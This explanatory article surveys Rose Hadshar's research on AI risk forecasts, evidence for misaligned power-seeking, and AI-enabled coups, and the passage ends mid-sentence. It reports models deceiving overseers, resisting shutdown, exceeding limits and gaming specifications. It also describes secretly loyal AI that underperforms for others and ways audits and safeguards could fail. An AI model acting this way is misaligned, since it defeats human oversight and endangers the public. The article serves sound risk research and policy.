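# Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups and extreme power concentration

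## Rose Hadshar and her early work on the likelihood of AI catastrophe

Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. Her recent work is about how such AI could let a few people take or hold power over everyone else. It includes a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, written with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and an article on extreme power concentration for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Her earlier work was about the risk that AI systems might themselves cause a catastrophe, and how much anyone can know about its likelihood.

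According to Forethought's page *Rose Hadshar*, she was a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied long-term risks. She then spent three years as a contract researcher on AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. She worked with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics. During those years she helped to draft the Forecasting Research Institute's report on AI risk and timelines. In October 2023 she published a review of the evidence for existential risk from AI through AI Impacts, a research group.

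### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Before 2022, most estimates of such risks came from single authors. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, wanted estimates from many people answering the same carefully defined questions. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead.

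In their joint post on the AI results, Hadshar and the institute give the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But their table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so they must have swapped the two figures, and the correct split is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the institute, explained the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

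1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

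Participants also explained their reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

To reward accuracy on questions with near dates, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to earn most by stating the probability they really believe. Because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, participants gave their own estimates on the long-run questions without payment, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The institute paid only for the accuracy of those predictions, a method called reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and colleagues had found that people who predicted superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions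 as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. Hadshar's post describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament report relies mainly on the unpaid estimates.

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. These were the median answers:

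| Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times that of the superforecasters. Even so, the superforecasters rated AI as the largest single source of extinction risk, about five times as large as nuclear war. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, with a 4% chance by 2100. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the biggest share.

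Different views of what AI would be able to do explained little of the gap. Experts expected an advanced AI system, under a long technical definition, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. In the written debates, the doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, since millions of people live in remote places, and that governments would regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. The worried participants answered that people would give AI control of those systems because it would run them more efficiently. They also argued that an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once.

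Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

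That last finding is part of a pattern in which participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks themselves. Among AI experts, the best fifth on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is only weak evidence for the low numbers, because that fifth consisted of five people, and because the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

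There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. Some of the most alarmed may have been too busy to join, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023) pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. They also cited the institute's separate survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds ("one in a million") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but this was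 a personal view, not a test result.

The institute planned six follow-up posts on AI but dropped one. The other five were an overview, a post on AI risk, a post on timelines and two on inputs to other groups' models of when transformative AI might arrive. Hadshar is a co-author of the post on AI risk, and according to Forethought, her drafting work also covered timelines.

### What the first results showed

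By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what in fact happened:

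| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000.

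The forecasts were also not especially accurate overall. Individual participants did not beat two very simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which simple formulas predict well. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

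The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but the data give little reason to trust their 3% more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. When the institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their view of long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero. Participants who predicted the near future well were about as worried about 2100 as those who didn't.

A later project at the institute suggests that this will not change soon. It had 22 people in two groups study each other's arguments for 50 to 100 hours. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to even the best question resolving by 2030 would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the worried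 group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance.

The 2025 results on timing are also the ones that bear most directly on the superforecasters' estimate. Some of the superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament. Hadshar and the institute report that this group's median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% in the tournament. In the survey it was 1%, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (here meaning AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour) arrives by 2070. If AI is coming faster than they thought in 2022, their own reasoning implies a figure nearer 1%, which is still only a third of the experts' estimate.

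### The 2023 review of the evidence

The tournament recorded people's beliefs, and a year later Hadshar (2023) examined what evidence could support such beliefs in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She considered one route to disaster, misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system acquires resources or influence to pursue goals its makers did not intend. The argument has four steps: AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous; some of them are misaligned, with goals that diverge from human ones; some of those seek power; and humanity permanently loses control as a result. Hadshar reviewed the evidence for the two middle steps, using published research, a database of examples she compiled, and interviews with six AI researchers. All six worked on existential risk, and she notes that she interviewed no sceptics. Even so, most of the six called the evidence at least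 somewhat speculative.

She found the strongest evidence for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers specified but not what they wanted. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored highest by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. The researcher Victoria Krakovna has listed more than 70 such cases, most from games and simulations but some from systems in use. One American health-care algorithm used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses.

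No case of specification gaming had been catastrophic. Hadshar argues that for a case to be catastrophic, the wrong goal would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting, but then diverge enormously from the intended goal after deployment. She found some tentative signs that the problem was getting worse. In one experiment, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than weaker ones, sometimes suddenly, which would make the failure hard to catch in advance.

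Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the designers' specification is fine. During training, the system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one, but in new conditions the two goals lead to different behaviour. Researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar judged the evidence that goal misgeneralization will cause harm to be weak. Every example she found was a demonstration, sometimes with a crude difference between training and test, and none had hurt anyone. Researchers could see only the agent's behaviour, so they could not tell whether it had a goal or merely a habit of going up and right. A wrong goal also often makes a system useless. An image classifier that has learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours, because doctors tend to photograph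 those tumours beside a ruler, will fail at diagnosis, and a hospital that tests it properly will not use it.

For power-seeking, by contrast, the theory was strong but there was little empirical evidence. The theory starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, keeps its goals and gathers resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose, for example, that being switched off leads to one final state, while staying on leaves a choice of three others. If the four states receive rewards at random, the best state is among those three in three cases out of four, so for most possible goals the agent does best by staying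 on. Later proofs extended the result to agents that choose imperfectly and to some that learn their goals through training.

These results apply to systems that pursue goals consistently, and whether training produces such systems is a separate question. Hadshar found a few toy demonstrations of misaligned power-seeking but no public example in the real world. Language models did sometimes express a wish to gain power or avoid shutdown, but they may only have been repeating text from their training data. The systems of 2023 may not yet have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. That would explain the lack of evidence, but it is not itself evidence of misaligned power-seeking. One interviewee said that intelligent critics make a similar complaint. They argue that governments do not normally adopt very expensive policies on arguments of this kind, and that anyone who accepted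 such arguments would have to accept many other strange claims.

Hadshar called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She thought it did not justify great confidence either that the danger was large or that there was none, and that being unable to rule the danger out was itself a cause for serious concern.

Her statement that there were no public examples is now out of date. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside testers published cases, mostly from artificial tests, in which models deceived their overseers, tried to avoid shutdown or went beyond the limits set for them. This evidence strengthens her concern, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is, because researchers still disagree about whether this behaviour reflects lasting goals.

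### AI takeover and seizures of power by people

In 2023, Hadshar was worried about AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves gain control over humanity. People could also seize power with the help of AI systems that might be working exactly as intended. Reliable alignment would greatly reduce the danger of AI takeover, but it wouldn't stop a president or a company head from giving well-behaved systems an illegitimate order, and it might make those systems more useful for carrying it out. The tournament's figures don't show how likely either outcome is, because its definitions of catastrophe and extinction count deaths, which excludes a coup that leaves most people alive or a bloodless AI takeover.

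Both dangers grow if AI improves very quickly, because one developer's systems could get far ahead of all others before governments or rivals could react. This could happen in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems speed up progress by doing the research that produces better AI systems. In March 2025, Hadshar published several papers on intelligence explosions with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, including *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, according to Forethought's list of her work.

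The systems could then form an AI workforce, with many copies doing work that would otherwise need human employees, officials or soldiers. Misaligned copies would already hold positions from which they could take control, while obedient ones would free whoever commanded them from needing the cooperation of people who might refuse.

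## How a small group could use AI to stage a coup

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, but the group cannot carry it out alone. Soldiers have to follow its orders or stand aside, and afterwards officials and workers have to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader with enough capable AI systems would no longer need people who might refuse. Forethought published the report in April 2025, but Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy.

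Even today, a small number of active plotters can carry out a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explained why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that coups depend on expectations, because soldiers do not want to fight each other and most will side with whoever seems to have won already. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But the new rulers still need everyone else to go along with them. Davidson mentioned another military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it gave up power. With enough AI systems to do other people's work, that government might have ignored the public's opposition.

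The argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The systems would surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. The argument does not assume that anyone has solved alignment. Plotters might use systems that only seemed obedient, and the coup might succeed for a while before those systems took power themselves.

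### The size of an AI workforce

To show how many people AI could replace, Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies of a human-level system one company could run in 2030. The calculation has four steps:

1. The research group Epoch AI projects that the largest AI company will own the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would run at 40% of capacity, which gives roughly 10²³ operations a second in total.
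2. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
3. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³).
4. A copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, whereas an average US worker works about 1,800. That is almost five times as many, so the copies would equal between 5 million and 50 billion human workers.

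The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, entirely because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end because they think recent progress suggests the lower brain estimates are closer to the truth, and they expect AI to become more efficient. They say that AI could put more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now, "by orders of magnitude". About 20 million people work in research and development of all kinds, so 50 billion AI workers would easily justify that claim, but 5 million would not. The estimate also assumes human-level efficiency and that no chips are used for training new models or serving customers.

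An AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, does 30 days of human thinking in one day. At a hundred times human speed, it would do 300. But on a fixed number of chips, a company that runs copies ten times as fast can run only a tenth as many. Speed lets the company finish one piece of work sooner, but it doesn't increase the total above.

Developers described much smaller teams in 2026. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on a famous problem in fluid dynamics, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about 1% of the lowest estimate for 2030, although this was one team on one problem and OpenAI could presumably have run more agents.

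### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

A large workforce is dangerous in this way only if a few people control it. One way to give them that control is singular loyalty, where AI systems are openly built to obey one leader or small group above the law or the institution. Heads of state, military commanders and company executives could push for this using authority they already hold. An American president, as commander-in-chief, has a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow presidential orders. Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution is plainly meant to limit such control. But its drafters did not foresee a robot army, and he could not be confident that its wording would forbid one loyal to the president.

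Courts, legislators and the press would object, and Davidson and colleagues expect heavy pressure for AI systems that follow the law. They doubt this pressure would be enough, partly because correct behaviour is hard to specify. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots at a time of rising tension and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots carry out illegal orders. In another scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that will follow any legal instruction, after managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity. That AI would help with any harmful act that lawmakers had not yet banned.

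A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI system, to advance one person's or group's interests. A secretly loyal system would look for ways to help that person or group in any situation, whereas a backdoor makes a system misbehave only on a few rare inputs. Executives at a leading AI company are best placed to create a secret loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might also manage it. Once AI does the company's research, an executive could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running parts of the government or the army.

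By then there might be few human developers left to notice. Outside inspectors might have weaker AI than the company, or no access to its training data. In 2025 this was still a distant prospect. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect, and putting it into a major model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

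Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. This could happen if one developer gets far ahead. The cost of building the most advanced models was rising by a factor of two and a half each year, which could leave only a few projects, and a government might merge those on security grounds. Davidson also thought there was a 40% chance that, once AI took over AI research, better software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months. A developer four months behind would then trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

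Access could also narrow inside the leading company. Its managers might keep dangerous capabilities from the public and most staff, while the chief executive or the head of state demanded unrestricted use. Once AI replaced researchers, they would no longer need access.

The report includes evidence against this trend. Four groups trained models near the highest cost level between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have since. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling threefold each year, which helps developers who are behind catch up. Davidson and colleagues think the forces towards concentration are stronger, but this is a forecast about what happens after AI automates research, so past data cannot confirm or refute it.

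Each of the three conditions makes the others easier to reach. An executive whose AI staff obey only him can order them to insert secret loyalties. A president with the best AI adviser can ask how to get loyal systems into the army and which systems would go along with a coup. Secretly loyal AI can also create exclusive access by working at full capability for the person it serves and deliberately doing worse for everyone else. In the report's fictional example, the director of a single US government project does all of this in turn and finally orders combat robots to surround the White House.

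### Routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup using military AI. The simplest relies on a flawed command structure, in which the army's AI systems give too much weight to one person's orders. This requires no secrecy or hacking. A leader could also have an AI adviser search for legal arguments that would get the systems to comply, including loopholes that a human officer would not take seriously.

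Secret loyalties in military AI would give control to somebody outside the chain of command. The armed forces would test the systems they bought, but the loyalties might have been built in years earlier, at the company that developed the AI. Buying from several contractors might not help if they had all used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

That common origin would also help a hacker, because systems that run the same software have the same weaknesses. Someone with far better cyber capabilities than the defenders could disable some autonomous weapons and take over others. Armies are already hacked, but they have too few autonomous weapons for a hacker to stage a coup with them.

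All three routes require the state to have deployed autonomous weapons widely, but a group could also build up force in secret without that. Raising a private army today takes many people and a lot of time, so somebody finds out. If AI designed and manufactured the weapons, few people would need to know. A head of state might abuse procurement rules to create a personal guard. A company with a near-monopoly on AI could openly build factories and general-purpose robots, and convert them to military use only when the government tried to break it up.

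AI could also help people seize power by older methods. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside mature democracies. Since then, observers have worried more about backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power while working within the political system, as in Venezuela and Hungary. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. Loyal AI systems could also replace officials who might refuse orders or leak information. This would be worst in bodies such as electoral commissions. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might also care less about its citizens.

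Exclusive access to AI would also give the group better political strategy and propaganda, and perhaps control over what soldiers believe. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that a coup had already succeeded. Singh thinks this belief determines whether a coup succeeds.

### Restricted access in 2026

A year after the report, AI companies and the US government were restricting access to the strongest models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected partners. The partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations,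 according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the decision to restrict access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and returned Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved.

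By November Anthropic was selling two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that limit help with hacking and dangerous biology. Only vetted organisations could use the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These events support the prediction that developers would hold back their most dangerous capabilities, and they show how quickly a government can decide who uses a model. But access was far from exclusive, since about 200 organisations were in Glasswing, including several of Anthropic's competitors. Rival models were also close behind. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on one software engineering test, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the Google model came first on a test of business tasks. Such comparisons leave out any unreleased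 models the companies use internally.

In *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (May 2026), forum contributor callumzc argues that Mythos lets a smaller group disrupt important systems at a critical moment, and that a private company now decides which institutions get help to defend themselves. The second point is true however responsibly Anthropic behaves. The first is weaker evidence of coup risk, because a coup by hacking depends on armies full of autonomous weapons, which a better hacking tool does not create, and plotters who caused disruption would still need people to obey them afterwards.

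### Objections and replies

Armies usually buy new technology slowly. Existing suppliers protect their contracts, and officers distrust machines they don't understand. Hadshar accepted this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Bureaucratic slowness worries her more than it reassures her, because an army that has deployed little AI will have little practice at vetting it, and might then have to adopt it suddenly. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can build one new weapon fast under pressure, but replacing soldiers throughout an army is a different task that nobody has done.

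Hadshar and Davidson both add that plotters would not need the whole army. Davidson suggested to Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A coup would therefore require less automation. But if human soldiers remained, the result would depend on what they believed and whether they fought back, as it does in coups today.

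Davidson concedes that detection may also keep up with concealment. Training records or curious employees could expose an executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model. So could tests not yet invented, since someone could examine a stored copy of the model five years later. Military equipment would involve hundreds of different systems, and keeping hidden control over all of them might be very hard. He thinks that for most of an intelligence explosion, any analysis of such a plan might conclude that the executive could get caught.

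Hadshar answers that if one supplier had a very large lead, only its own AI would be powerful enough to inspect its products, and that AI could not be trusted to do so. Her answer works only if such a lead appears. Better detection would do little to stop a president who demands loyalty openly, because that president has no need to conceal it.

Filan raised the related objection that a company able to give its AI a hidden loyalty should fear that the same AI has hidden goals of its own, and so hesitate to give it control of an army. Davidson replied that the company could run tests it had not trained the system to pass. He agreed that real fear of misalignment would hold plotters back, but he expects companies to deploy their systems widely anyway.

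Competition between developers is a stronger protection, at least against companies. Davidson thinks that even two independent developers would provide much of the benefit, because each could inspect the other's systems and an army could require both to agree. The close race of 2026 therefore helps for as long as it lasts. Competition protects less against a head of state. Hadshar points out that several competing companies could all sell to a government that insisted on personal loyalty, and that this could happen without an intelligence explosion. A company would need a very large intelligence explosion to build a secret robot army.

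Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson thinks this is because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, a safeguard that automation could remove. If he is right, the low rate of past coups is weak evidence about the risk from an automated army, though there are no past cases that show the danger either. Leaders who dismantle democracy from within are a more familiar danger. Davidson also told 80,000 Hours in an earlier interview that democracy has been the exception over the broad span of history.

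The report calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability, and it makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. When Filan asked about the United States, Davidson put the risk at 10%, about the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". To explain it, he supposed a 40% chance that a company leader would decide to do something so extreme and a 40% chance that it would work. These multiply to 16%, and he added that also counting the government route might push the total higher.

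## Safeguards against AI-enabled coups and their limits

Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could reduce the risk of an AI-enabled coup to very low levels if work on them starts well before AI can meaningfully help plotters. They propose three kinds. Rules for legitimate use mainly address singular loyalty by settling in advance which orders an AI system should refuse. Technical enforcement mainly addresses secret loyalty, which people cannot detect just by writing rules. Spreading power among more people addresses exclusive access and also gives those people the means to notice when somebody breaks the rules.

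### Rules for legitimate use

A developer can write rules into its contracts with governments and into its model spec, the document that describes how an AI system should behave and that the developer trains the system to follow. A company can adopt or drop an internal policy quickly, whereas laws would be harder both to pass and to remove.

The most general rule, known as law-following AI, is that AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would be very excited to see this in government systems, and credited the idea to O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI. Such systems would refuse a head of state's order to cancel an election, as an honest official would. But in a constitutional crisis the branches of government may disagree about what the law is, and an AI system may not know enough about the situation to judge. Some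 steps towards a coup may also be legal, such as planting a secret loyalty in a model, which Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit separately. Rules that are too strict also make the systems less useful, which gives a power-seeking leader a respectable reason to scrap the rules.

The report recommends that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior officers, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. This is easier to build than a weapon that can judge whether an order is legal, since the system only has to check that the right people have approved. The safeguard fails if the president has appointed everyone whose approval is needed. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want autonomous weapons to refuse some orders that a commander insists are legal. In 2025, military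 AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for legality. The report accepts that people may be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment.

American rules on autonomous weapons consist only of a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Its suggestions include limiting how much autonomous force one human can command and geofencing weapons so that they don't work in certain places.

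Each of the other rules blocks a particular route to a coup. Armies should use AI from several independent companies to develop their systems, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI cannot affect every weapon. Developers should use their best hacking tools to secure important systems before releasing those tools widely. Neither a company nor a small group of officials should do advanced weapons research without oversight from other parts of government. Governments should not use AI for partisan ends. Davidson and colleagues say they are very uncertain which rules would work best.

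### Technical enforcement

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. Davidson and colleagues want them to use the same methods against coups and to have several independent groups search for gaps. A single conversation may not reveal a plot, because lobbying is legal and people look for software flaws to fix them as well as to exploit them. Developers should therefore also keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions, taking each user's job into account. Reviewing logs helps only if plotters need the model many times. In an army, a single order that the AI obeys might be enough, so Davidson and colleagues advise against deploying AI there until it is far more robust.

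A model might pass every test because somebody trained it to pass. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams of researchers examined a model that had one. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. The report therefore recommends that companies give auditors the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a full history of changes. The experiment supports this recommendation, but it is weaker evidence that audits would catch a loyalty hidden by AI much more capable than the auditors' own AI.

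Information security normally protects a company from outsiders and junior staff. To guard against coups, it also has to constrain the most senior executives, who might demand a model without guardrails that follows almost any instruction. A company could require several people to approve each use of such a model, or never train one. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked Davidson and colleagues why companies needed these models at all, one reply was that a company could make a copy for a particular safety test and then delete it. But staff often fine-tune models, giving them extra training for research, and any fine-tuning could remove the guardrails. The report offers no solution to this problem and calls for more research. It also recommends stress-testing all the protections together.

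### A chief executive seeking secret loyalty

Suppose the head of a leading AI company wants its future systems to be secretly loyal. The safeguards should stop the plan at several points:

1. **Planning.** The executive asks a model without guardrails how to stay in charge, and it suggests a secret loyalty. If nobody can use such a model alone, the executive may never form the plan. This fails if the executive demands private access on grounds of productivity and nobody can refuse.
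2. **Training.** The executive tells the company's AI researchers to build in the loyalty. Their model spec should make them refuse, and logs should record the request. Different human teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review the code. The executive could fine-tune the refusals away or divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. If AI has replaced the human teams, the executive also controls the reviewers.
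3. **Auditing.** Outside auditors search the model and its training data. They may fail if the company shows them only the finished model, or if their own AI is much weaker. If they borrow the company's AI, it may have the same loyalty.
4. **Storage.** The company computes a digital fingerprint of the finished model and keeps copies in several places. A later change to the model would change the fingerprint. But if the loyalty was there from the start, the fingerprint will match perfectly.
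5. **Military use.** The army buys from several developers, whose systems monitor one another. This fails if one company is so far ahead that the army depends on it.

An employee could expose the plan at any stage, if the company still has employees and the law protects whistleblowers. If five independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching the executive, the plan would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting past them all. In practice, several checks depend on the same human staff, so an executive who replaced those people would weaken all of those checks at once. This makes it especially important to keep separate human teams in control. Davidson and colleagues recommend doing so even after AI can do all the development work, although it would presumably slow a company down at that point.

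### Who should have access

Spreading power would first require developers to disclose what their models can do, what their model specs contain and how they use their computing power. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* also proposes stronger whistleblower protection and more data centres in democracies outside the United States. She wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have very good AI, so that the executive branch is not the only part of the state with access to it.

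Sharing a dangerous capability with everyone would give it to terrorists and hostile states, but restricting it to one person or group would make a coup much easier. Locking it away from everybody sounds safest. But if the lock fails, whoever breaks it may become the only user. Davidson and colleagues therefore prefer to give dangerous capabilities to several trusted parties who watch one another, and to release everything else to the public. They think most capabilities carry negligible risk. Their advice differs for the four that matter most in a coup:

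| Capability | Who should have access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Military | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | Prevent both wide proliferation and a private army |
| Cyber | People securing critical systems first, others later | Repair weaknesses before attackers find them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors | Stop anyone from creating loyalties that others cannot detect |
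| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise company staff and directors, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Stop one group from outmanoeuvring everyone else |

In 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first, which resembles the report's advice on cyber capabilities. The report adds that several parties should monitor the defenders, since a person who finds a weakness can exploit it instead of repairing it. Within AI companies, the report would exclude executives and the staff who do the last stages of training, because they are best placed to plant secret loyalties.

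### A single project or an international one

Some Americans, including a congressional commission, have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would merge the leading developers into one. Davidson and colleagues advise against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting loyalties in AI systems, so nobody outside could check its work. It would face no competitive pressure to share its best systems. The government and army would also depend on one supplier, so any flaw or hidden loyalty would affect all the AI they used.

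Davidson and Hadshar had compared the options in more detail in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They called centralisation "probably net bad" but stressed that they were very uncertain. The arguments in favour are about racing and security:

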